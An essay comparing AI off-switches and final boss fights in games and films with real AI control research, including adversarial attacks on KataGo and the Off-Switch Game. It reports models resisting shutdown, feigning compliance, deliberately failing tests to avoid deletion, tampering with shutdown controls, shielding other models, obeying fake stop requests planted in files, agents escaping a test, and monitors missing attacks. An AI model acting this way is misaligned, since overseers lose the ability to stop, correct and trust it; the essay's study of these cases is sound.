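| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

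Most of the new attacks again involved surrounding a ring, with changes to its size or the stones inside it. The differences hardly matter to a human player, and it is easy to teach a beginner to defend against all of them. The 91 per cent result came from a different attack, in which KataGo kept giving the attacker two stones for no good reason. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

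The defences partly worked. KataGo could learn to stop any particular attack with fairly little computing power, and in the nine-round contest finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness. So far KataGo has been much like the bosses of *Warning Forever*, with extra protection where the last attack hit it.

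*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a work on making AI systems more reliable, still used the KataGo attack as a leading example of the problem in December 2025. The newest network in the published tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how easily someone could beat the latest version. KataGo remains stronger than the best human players in ordinary play. 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reported in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026, resigning after 245 moves.

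### Finding a flaw and planting one

KataGo's blind spot gives some support to stories in which a hero beats a superior machine by finding its weakness. KataGo is better at Go than any human, but it has a weakness that a person can exploit to defeat it. Pelrine's games were much like a boss fight, since both involve luring the opponent into a mistake and then striking.

Capcom, though, put the Sector Guard's canister there for players to shoot. The designers decided how long it should stay open and tested the game to make sure players could cope. If testers had failed to find the canister, Capcom could have made it bigger or brighter. Nobody made KataGo's blind spot easy to find. Enthusiasts and professionals used the program from 2019 onwards, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw. The program gave no sign of it, since its estimated chance of winning stayed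 high until the end of the games it lost this way.

Training also tends to remove the kind of weakness that a game designer puts in. A program that plays copies of itself millions of times learns to avoid its more obvious mistakes because the copies exploit them. The remaining flaws are likely to be hard to find. Wang and colleagues needed a program of their own and the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single high-end graphics chip to find the ring attack.

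The researchers also had favourable conditions for the search. KataGo's code and networks were public, so they could play against a copy for as long as they liked. The copy did not learn from the games or detect that anything was wrong, and losing to it had no consequences for them. A player who dies and tries a boss again has some of the same advantages. Once the researchers knew the trick, Pelrine could carry it out alone, but finding it took a search that no person could have done by hand.

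A planted weakness is also more dependable. A successful hack opens the canister on the hundredth attempt just as on the first, and Capcom has no wish to stop players from reaching it. Wu, by contrast, started training KataGo to resist the ring attack soon after the researchers published it, and the original attacker became useless against the newer networks. The researchers could find new attacks, but they had to search again each time, with no guarantee of success.

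## Off-switches in fiction and in real AI systems

The most useful weakness a writer can plant in an AI is an off-switch, meaning any single way of stopping it, such as a button, a code, a virus or a removable part. A hero with an off-switch doesn't have to be stronger or cleverer than the machine, and only has to reach the right spot. Stories that end this way usually rely on four assumptions:

1. The AI runs in one place.
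2. The switch works.
3. The AI cannot prevent people from using it.
4. Stopping the AI ends the harm.

### HAL and HADES

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, and the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole begin to suspect that the fault is in HAL. They shut themselves in a small pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole during a repair outside the ship, locks Bowman out and cuts off life support to the hibernating crew members. Bowman uses his pod's clamps to open an emergency airlock and gets back in. He then climbs into the crawlspace that holds HAL's circuits and pulls out its modules one by one. As its mind fades, HAL sings "Daisy Bell".

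HAL resists seriously in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, foreseeing the disconnection and killing nearly everyone on board to prevent it. The other assumptions about off-switches still hold, because HAL's mind fits into one small space, the modules slide out, and the killing stops when HAL does. HAL controls the doors and the air supply but, conveniently, can't keep the emergency airlock shut or block the way to its own modules.

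In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, characters try twice to switch off a rogue AI called HADES. Before the story begins, GAIA, the larger AI that HADES is part of, blows itself up to stop HADES. HADES survives, and without GAIA the machines that look after the planet become aggressive. Later the heroine, Aloy, fights through the machines attacking the city of Meridian and stabs HADES with a device called the master override, which ends the war.

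A scene after the credits shows that the override didn't destroy HADES. It flees, and Sylens, a man who has been helping Aloy for his own reasons, captures it for questioning. In the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), Aloy finds HADES badly damaged and deletes it for good. By then this solves very little, because life on Earth is still dying without GAIA to look after it, and the signal that set HADES off came from Nemesis, another artificial mind that is on its way to destroy the planet. Sequels need new threats, so this plot may have been as much a commercial decision as a comment on off-switches. But players of both games learn that HADES could leave the place where Aloy stabbed it, and that stopping it didn't remove the larger danger.

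### Finding the plug

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that companies could turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off-switch.

A company that controls access to its system can still withdraw it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A developer can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. Stopping copies all over the world would take much more drastic measures, some of which the research institute RAND has studied.

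Somebody also has to know that a system needs stopping. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions, escaped onto the internet during a test of their hacking abilities. About 700 of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI was best placed to switch the agents off but apparently didn't realise that it should, and it traced the intrusion to them four days later.

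People may not use an off-switch even when it works and is in plain sight. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and caught his shirt in the steps. For more than twenty minutes people walked past a marked stop button without pressing it, and he later died. With AI, it is often unclear who has the right to press the button. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the main obstacle was a lack of clear authority to order one in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and a lack of technical means in cases involving vehicles and robots. These are incidents people noticed and reported, so the percentages may not hold for AI failures in general.

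Laws on AI off-switches tend to describe the switch but not the rules for using it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but according to Perez it does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached the US Congress in July 2026, but Congress has not passed any law of this kind.

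Stopping a machine can also cause harm. Operators who shut down a chemical plant too abruptly may cause the leak they were trying to prevent. In *Here's How We Can Stop Rogue A.I. From Imitating HAL 9000* (Brown, 2016), the researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point about Google's search algorithm. Nobody designed it to be impossible to turn off, he says, but so much now depends on it that turning it off would have serious financial and legal consequences. Harm can also continue after a shutdown, as when a deepfake keeps circulating long after the program that made it has been turned off.

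### Why an AI might resist

HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. His reasoning is close to Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Choosing a harmless goal therefore does not remove the problem. A robot whose only goal is to bring its owner coffee has a reason to prefer a plan in which nobody can switch it off before it delivers the coffee, even if it does not fear death.

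If the machine also plans better than its owners, it may well stop them from reaching the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests that switching off an advanced AI might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument leaves too much out. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an AI may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop once somebody asks. A catastrophe would also hinder many of the goals an AI might have, which gives it a reason to stop if people warn it that one is coming.

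This is a good objection to the claim that AI systems are bound to resist. The coffee argument shows that a system has a reason to avoid being stopped, but a stronger reason might outweigh it. That depends on whether developers can build such a reason into the system, and people disagree about how hard that is.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game between a robot and a human to show that a machine has an incentive to keep its off-switch if it tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is.

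The robot is considering an action, such as booking a holiday for its human owner. The action is worth U to the human. U is positive if the human would be glad of it and negative if not, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot has three options. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off-switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

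Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Suppose too that the human is rational, which here means always allowing good actions and stopping bad ones.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
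| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

The same holds for any other numbers. Here U is the action's value and E is an average weighted by probability. A robot that decides alone must make one choice for all possibilities, so the best it can get is max(E[U], 0), the larger of the action's average value and zero. A rational human chooses after seeing whether the action is good or bad, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can never be less than max(E[U], 0), because the human could always make the same choice in every case. The robot therefore loses nothing by deferring, and the human's decision gives it information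 about what the human wants.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking.

It can also go into reverse if the human makes mistakes. Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring is then worth 6 − 10e. With one mistake in ten it is worth 5, which is still better than acting. A human who pressed the switch at random would be wrong half the time, and deferring would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to ignore the switch. Now make the robot 95 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9, and deferring to the human who makes one mistake in ten is worth only 8.5. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. (Hadfield-Menell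 and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake, but the pattern is similar.)

A machine is sometimes right to ignore its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. The worry is that a machine will wrongly treat its adult owners like the toddler. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use to them.

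The model is much simplified. The game lasts one round, and the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. The model also applies only to a robot that is trying to serve the human. The paperclip maker isn't, so it would gain nothing from asking.

A different approach from the same year concerned machines that learn by trial and error, which may learn to avoid interruptions if people keep interrupting them. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute looked for ways to interrupt such machines without teaching them this. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* describes their solution as a signal that makes the machine behave as if it had decided to stop by itself. The magazine also noted that a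 sufficiently advanced AI could probably read the study and remove the mechanism.

### What models did when told to stop

In 2025 researchers began to report that some language models interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad describes the most prominent of these studies, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems to solve. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three of the most capable models got round the shutdown and kept solving problems about nine times in ten. When told to allow the shutdown, two of them almost always did, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted most of the time. It nearly always complied when told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

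A team at DeepMind suspected that the models were confused rather than trying to survive. The models had been told to solve the problems, and it wasn't obvious that stopping mattered more. When the team explained exactly how to comply, none of the three models it tested resisted. Thorstad adds that this was one task, that most of the resistance came from one model, and that nothing bad would have happened if the models had carried on.

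The DeepMind result is good evidence against a survival instinct but weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, which does not assume one. The coffee robot also avoids shutdown only because it has a job to finish. Researchers later tested more directly whether a clear instruction to stop reliably outweighs the job, which is what matters in practice.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on programming tasks, and gave the agent a tool for checking whether the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, told to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before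 running out of budget".

Without the checking tool, most of the models disobeyed more often. In one set of tasks, the researchers also hid fake stop requests in the files that agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4 per cent of genuine requests on these tasks, but it obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. Claude Fable 5 obeyed one fake and ignored 23 per cent of the genuine requests. An agent that stops whenever anyone tells it to is easy to sabotage, so a good off-switch has to work only for the right people. Fictional off-switches rarely have this problem, since the hero is usually the only person trying to use them.

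Tests that put more pressure on the models found more resistance. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated person ask an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. Across fifteen models, agents tried to prevent or delay the outcome in 26.4 per cent of conversations, with rates from 4 to 64 per cent depending on the model. When agents had to carry out the step themselves, they seldom refused openly. More often they agreed and then didn't do it, so anyone reading only the conversation could have thought they had complied.

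Some of this does look like self-protection. In one scenario, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24 per cent of conversations when a high score would lead to their deletion, compared with 5 per cent when it would not. Other cases look more like concern for people. Agents that had to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted 10 per cent of the time, but 54 per cent if the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. The measure is also broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but in the Off-Switch Game a good robot lets the human decide.

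Rates were lower in ordinary office work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models realistic tasks in which it would help to break a rule, for example by tampering with the controls that were about to shut down a computer they were using. The models took such shortcuts in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of them. Shortcuts were much more common when there was no permitted way to finish the job.

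These percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into one rate of resistance. Together they do address Thorstad's objection to relying on a single task, since models from several developers sometimes failed to stop in many different situations. His other objection, that continuing would have done no real harm, still applies because the tests used simulations and replayed work. The tests also can't show how a much more capable system would behave. For now, most models usually stop when someone they can identify clearly asks them to, so they comply more than HAL did, but not reliably enough for an emergency shutdown.

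### The emergency stops of 2026

Companies have been building systems to stop an AI from outside, partly because they cannot count on it to stop when asked. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed how it responds to misbehaving agents. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It says the current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened.

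Anthropic also uses AI to watch for sabotage, and has published figures on how much it misses. In one test, the monitor reviewed 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It missed half of them on all ten tries and reliably caught only eight. The research group METR spent three weeks attacking the company's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

An AI used to monitor other AIs might also fail to report one that it expected people to shut down. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

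Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which is closer to the switch in a film. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of the credentials the product controls, but an agent that had stolen others might be able to carry on.

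The companies' written commitments seem to lag behind these products. Perez examined the safety frameworks of leading developers and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

Another proposal would put the switch in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI's computing power. An AI could not get round this just by copying itself to another computer with the same kind of chip. Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist, but that engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to evade them. Governments would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge AI chip, because chips sold without it would keep working.

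## Final battles in games and films

Stories about hostile AIs usually spend their last act on the hero's effort to reach the off-switch, and most end in a final battle. The hero meets one enemy in one place, and one decisive act by the hero settles the whole conflict. In video games, this battle is the final boss fight. HAL's disconnection in *2001: A Space Odyssey* follows the same pattern, although by then HAL can do little except plead.

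Large dangers in real life seldom end in a single decisive battle. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and vaccinators in dozens of countries worked for more than a decade to eradicate it. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in 1977, and officials then spent two years checking that nobody else had it.

### SHODAN's last plan

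For most of *System Shock*, the player, a hacker, spoils SHODAN's plans one at a time. SHODAN wants to destroy Earth's cities with the station's mining laser, so the hacker wrecks the laser by firing it into the station's shields. SHODAN then prepares to release a virus on Earth, and the hacker jettisons the chambers where the virus is growing. When SHODAN starts copying itself into Earth's computer networks, the hacker blows up the four antennas it is using. Finally, the hacker sets the station to destroy itself and boards the bridge, which holds SHODAN's mainframe, just before SHODAN detaches it.

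The antennas matter most for the ending. If SHODAN had copied itself to Earth, no single fight could have finished it, so the writers had the hacker block its escape first. By the last scene, SHODAN is confined to one set of machines on one piece of a wrecked station. Shields protect those machines from weapons, but the hacker can use a nearby terminal to enter cyberspace, the game's picture of the inside of a computer network, and attack SHODAN there.

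UHS's *System Shock Hints*, a guide for players who are stuck, describes the final sequence as not very complicated. The player flips three switches, fetches a chip, plugs it into a panel and enters the terminal. SHODAN appears there as a distorted cone, which the player shoots with a weapon called the Pulser. Meanwhile, white dots spread across the screen as SHODAN downloads itself into the hacker's brain. If too many appear, the player sees SHODAN's face and loses. A player who wins in time sees the hacker back on the bridge, beside a monitor that reads "System Purged". SHODAN could presumably beat the hacker at anything that required planning, but the final battle is a timed shooting contest.

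The developers had considered a less comforting ending, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history of *System Shock*. After the player beat SHODAN, the game would have faked a crash and stopped responding to commands, leading the player to suspect that SHODAN had moved into their real computer. The released game has no such twist, but *System Shock 2* (1999) undid the victory by revealing that part of SHODAN had survived in a chamber that the hacker had jettisoned to save Earth from the virus.

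In the 2023 remake of *System Shock*, the hacker restores SHODAN's ethical constraints instead of destroying it. The original team had wanted to give players this choice but found it too difficult to build. The new ending is closer to the work of safety researchers, many of whom are trying to give machines the right goals, but the player still reaches it by shooting. According to Gamepressure's *System Shock Remake* (2023), the player must find three platforms and fire from each one until part of SHODAN's shield breaks.

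Players of the *System Shock* remake objected that they had spent the whole game collecting equipment for a big battle, only for the game to take it all away and give them one weapon. Stephen Kick, whose company Nightdive made the remake, acknowledged this criticism in PC Gamer's *The System Shock remake is getting a massive patch*, and Nightdive reworked the ending in 2024. These players wanted to win the fight through their own preparation, rather than have it made easier.

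### How Valve redesigned the fight with GLaDOS

The last fight in *Portal* is much easier than it feels. Chell, the test subject the player controls, finds GLaDOS hanging from the ceiling of a large round room. A metal sphere falls off it, and the player drops the sphere into an incinerator. GLaDOS then reveals that this was its morality core, which the scientists at Aperture Science had attached to stop it from flooding the laboratory with neurotoxin. Without the core, it can release the gas again, which will kill Chell in six minutes.

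A launcher fires rockets at Chell. The player's only tool makes pairs of linked portals, so that anything entering one comes out of the other, and the player uses them to redirect the rockets at GLaDOS. Each hit knocks off another sphere, which the player burns in the incinerator. After the last sphere burns, a malfunction tears the room apart and throws Chell and the remains of GLaDOS up to the surface.

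Valve had tried several other versions, as project lead Kim Swift and lead writer Erik Wolpaw explained in *Integrating Narrative and Design* (2008), a talk for other developers. They started by assuming that a puzzle game should end with a very hard puzzle.

In one early version, lasers followed the player, who had to redirect them to burn off the plugs that supplied GLaDOS. The lasers were boring to dodge and hard to aim, and players couldn't easily tell when one had hit them. Valve switched to rockets and added gun turrets, partly because testers who liked shooters wanted more combat. Players were then too busy avoiding bullets to pay attention to GLaDOS, and those who had enjoyed the slower puzzles finished the game frustrated. In another version, GLaDOS fled along a corridor and lured the player into a trap full of crushing pistons. Testers lost sight of GLaDOS and wandered around until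 they found a new area. According to Shacknews' *GDC 08* (2008), Wolpaw said that attempt "failed in every way possible".

The Portal Wiki's *Portal developer commentary*, a transcript of remarks Valve recorded for the game, describes an earlier climax in another room, where turrets ambushed the player by dropping from the ceiling and popping out of hidden hatches. Valve found in testing that several hours of puzzles had not prepared players for pure combat, so it cut most of the ambush.

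The solution came from a scene about three-quarters of the way through, in which GLaDOS tries to drop Chell into a fire. Testers kept saying this was the most intense part of the game and the puzzle was very hard. Valve was baffled, because the puzzle was about as simple as a portal puzzle can be. The player makes one portal within reach and another somewhere safe, then jumps through.

Swift and Wolpaw decided that the scene worked because players had little time, the fire looked frightening, GLaDOS was openly trying to kill them, and the puzzle was easy enough to let them take it all in. They planned the last fight the same way. The neurotoxin supplied the time limit. It was also easy to produce, since it needed only some green gas on the screen and Wolpaw had to write just six minutes of dialogue.

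Early testers had also ignored the incinerator because nobody had shown them how to use it, so Valve added a lesson to an earlier level. GLaDOS gives the player the Weighted Companion Cube, a box with hearts on it. She talks about it constantly, then orders the player to burn it at the end. By the last fight, players know how an incinerator works and have a grudge against GLaDOS. Swift said they learned far better without any pressure. Valve did the same for the last boss of *Portal 2* (2011), which had confused testers at first. A developer explains in The Portal Wiki's *Portal 2 developer commentary* that players now practise breaking glass pipes a level earlier, with no time limit.

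Valve wanted everyone to see the ending of *Portal*. Swift thought that nothing was more frustrating than reaching the finale of a game and being unable to beat the boss, and that a countdown makes a task seem harder than it is. The developers' talk gives no figures for how many players failed, but it leaves little doubt that they wanted players to feel they had narrowly escaped a murderous AI. They kept changing the AI until ordinary players could beat it and enjoy themselves.

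Someone in the audience asked why GLaDOS had an incinerator in its room, and Swift answered that Aperture had put it there in case GLaDOS ran amok. The room also has a red phone, and somebody's job was to sit beside it and call for help if the AI seemed to be turning sentient and godlike. Wolpaw called the people at Aperture "half geniuses, half morons". Another questioner wanted to know whether GLaDOS was still alive, and Swift asked if they had listened to "Still Alive", the song GLaDOS sings at the end.

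### Films in which heroes defeat an AI

Screenwriters have more freedom than Valve had, because a film's audience doesn't have to carry out the plan to defeat the AI. But even when the AI has no body or runs in thousands of places, screenwriters usually find a way to bring it within the hero's reach.

The simplest example is *I, Robot* (2004). VIKI, a robot manufacturer's central computer, must obey laws that require it to protect people. It concludes that humanity needs protection from itself, and sends robots into the streets to confine everyone to their homes. VIKI is a misaligned AI rather than a malicious one, and its reasoning resembles the Catalyst's in *Mass Effect*. The detective Del Spooner jumps onto VIKI's brain in the middle of the company's headquarters and injects it with microscopic machines that destroy it. The robots outside stop attacking at once.

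In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the AI Ultron can escape over the internet and has a large supply of robot bodies. It lifts a city into the air and plans to drop it like an asteroid. The writers have Vision, an android on the heroes' side, shut Ultron out of the internet. The heroes can then win by destroying the bodies, and Vision finishes off the last one.

The enemy in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, an AI with no body that has spread through the world's computer networks and is taking control of one country's nuclear weapons after another. The agent Ethan Hunt dives to a wrecked submarine to recover its original source code. Combined with a virus that one of his friends has written, the code can force the Entity into a storage drive in an underground vault. Hunt fights another man for the virus on a pair of biplanes, then combines it with the source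 code while falling through the air. In the vault, a pickpocket named Grace pulls out the drive at exactly the right instant, trapping the Entity in a device she can hold in her hand.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the heroes never meet the AI that threatens humanity. Skynet, a military computer, is going to start a nuclear war in 1997. It has sent a liquid-metal robot back in time to kill the boy who will one day lead the human resistance. The heroes blow up the research that would have led to Skynet, then fight the robot in a steelworks until a grenade knocks it into a vat of molten metal. The audience gets its final battle, but the world should be safe because nobody will build Skynet. In *Terminator 3* (2003), it turns out they only delayed the war.

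The original *Matrix* trilogy ends with a bargain. Machines have conquered the Earth and keep most people in a simulated world, which a program called Agent Smith helps to police. Neo, the hero, destroys Smith at the end of *The Matrix* (1999), but Smith returns. By *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Smith has copied himself over nearly everyone in the simulation and threatens the machines as well. Neo offers to stop him in exchange for peace. Neo lets Smith copy himself over him too, and the machines destroy every Smith through their connection to Neo's body. They then call off their attack on the last human city, but they still rule the planet. People survive because the machines needed Neo's help, which no one could count on.

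### Films in which the machine prevails

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus. Its builders seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can interfere with it, which also prevents them from interfering. Colossus discovers a similar computer in the Soviet Union and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it.

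Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, and his colleagues keep looking for a weak point. They try to overload the computer, and it has the programmers responsible shot. Technicians secretly replace parts of the missiles with duds during routine maintenance, but Colossus has noticed and punishes them by detonating two missiles in their silos. There is nobody to fight, because all the violence comes from weapons that people had already given it. At the end, Colossus announces that it will rule the world for humanity's benefit and tells Forbin that people will come to love it.

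*Ex Machina* (2014) takes place almost entirely in one house. Nathan, who runs a technology company, has built a humanlike AI called Ava, and he invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether it is conscious. Ava persuades Caleb that it cares for him and needs his help. In a fight near the end, Nathan smashes one of Ava's arms and dies of stab wounds. But the decisive moment came earlier, when Caleb reprogrammed the doors. Ava leaves Caleb locked inside and escapes by helicopter.

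These two films are exceptions among well-known stories about AI, but their plots still depend on people resisting, making mistakes and talking to the machine, because there would be very little plot if the AI killed everyone before they noticed.

### Good-story bias and fictional evidence

Bostrom described good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. He argued that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people would overestimate the probability of futures that make a good story, because those would seem more familiar.

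Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, without warning and without another civilisation taking its place. Such an ending may be much more likely than one in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch. One of the disasters he lists has no scene for a hero. Somebody tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

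Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that superintelligence could be catastrophic, went further in 2007, arguing that correcting for happy endings was not enough because a story isn't a forecast. A forecaster can give one outcome a 60 per cent chance and another 40, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in details such as the colour of the heroine's earrings. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told.

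Yudkowsky called the resulting mistake generalising from fictional evidence. He pointed out that people don't believe the films are real, and that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*. But when somebody suggests building a very intelligent machine, a listener may well ask whether that led to a war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened. Films can also narrow the discussion. People who start from *The Matrix* discuss who would win a war against machines, and may never ask what an AI would want or whether its makers could influence that.

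Both arguments are persuasive about how to reason, but neither shows that films make people too relaxed about AI. Disasters also make good stories, and a film about a hostile AI needs an attack as well as a victory. Such a film could lead viewers to overestimate both the chance of a war and the chance of winning it.

Films might lead people to overestimate the chance of an AI attack and underestimate the chance of losing to it, and these errors could cancel out. Suppose a careful person puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and the chance that people would lose at 80 per cent. The overall chance of defeat is then 8 per cent. Someone who has seen too many films might think an attack 40 per cent likely but expect people to lose only 20 per cent of the time, which also comes to 8 per cent. If the film fan thought an attack 60 per cent likely, the total would be 12 per cent, and they would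 be more frightened than the careful person. At 20 per cent, the total would be only 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that overconfidence about the battle can go with either too much fear or too little. Even when the totals agree, the difference could matter, because the film fan has more reason to prepare for a fight and the careful person has more reason to prevent one.

Bostrom allowed for part of this. He wrote that people who suspect a good-story bias should lower their confidence in dramatic possibilities and raise it in boring ones, which he thought would "possibly" increase the total risk. It might also reduce the total risk, because the most boring possibility is that AI never causes a catastrophe, and by Bostrom's rule that deserves more confidence too. The sudden end of humanity can also make a good story. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares told one, about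 an AI called Sable, in a popular book in 2025. They offered it as an illustration, but readers may remember it better than the arguments around it.

The same standard applies to films in which the machine wins. *Colossus* is no more evidence that an AI would beat humanity than *I, Robot* is evidence that a detective could stop one. Either film can still give viewers an idea they had not considered, such as the danger of building a computer that nobody can get into, but they have to judge that idea on evidence from outside the film.

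### Sixty attempts, or one

A film's writers decide its ending, so the liquid-metal robot always falls into the vat, but a game's player has to bring about the victory that the developers made possible. Players therefore also see the AI win, which film audiences usually don't. In the *System Shock* remake, they can even help it by firing the mining laser at Earth, in which case SHODAN triumphs and the hacker becomes a cyborg. Gamepressure points out that a player can reverse this by loading an earlier save.

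Defeats like these rarely become part of the story. Gamepressure's guide to the last fight advises saving the game before entering the final terminal, and a player who runs out of time in *Portal* starts the fight again. GLaDOS learns nothing from having won, and in the story Chell beats it at the first attempt. *System Shock*, however, gives its hero some second chances within the plot. SHODAN uses machines on each deck to turn people into cyborgs, and in the remake, according to Gamepressure, the hacker can take over these machines and come back to life in them.

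Retrying greatly improves a player's odds of beating a boss. Suppose the player has a 5 per cent chance of winning each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of losing 60 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05, so the player has about a 95 per cent chance of winning at least once in 60 attempts. In general, with a chance p of winning each of n attempts, the chance of at least one win is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

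Real players also learn, so the last column of the table assumes that the chance of winning rises by one percentage point after every defeat.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of winning at least once, at 5% each time | The same, if the player improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% |
| 60 | 95% | over 99.9% |

With even this modest improvement, 20 attempts give a player the same chance of winning at least once as 60 attempts without it. A persistent player will very probably defeat even a boss that beats them 19 times out of 20.

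The calculation fails if the same thing goes wrong every time. Suppose that one player in 20 notices the incinerator and wins, while the other 19 never notice it. A player picked at random still has a 5 per cent chance of winning, but making 60 attempts doesn't improve that chance. Valve could watch its testers, see what they were missing and add a lesson. When somebody gives a plan for controlling an AI a 5 per cent chance, they may mean that the plan either works every time or never works, and probably never works. If so, trying the same plan again after it failed would be useless.

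Yudkowsky thinks that people facing a superintelligence are on the top row of the table. He argued in 2022 that they have to align it, meaning give it goals that are safe for humanity, on the "first critical try". This is the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong, and if they are wrong, nobody will be left to try again. Bostrom had written much the same in 2002 about every threat to humanity's survival. He observed that people learned to manage earthquakes, droughts and epidemics by trial and error, but they can't learn from an error that kills them all.

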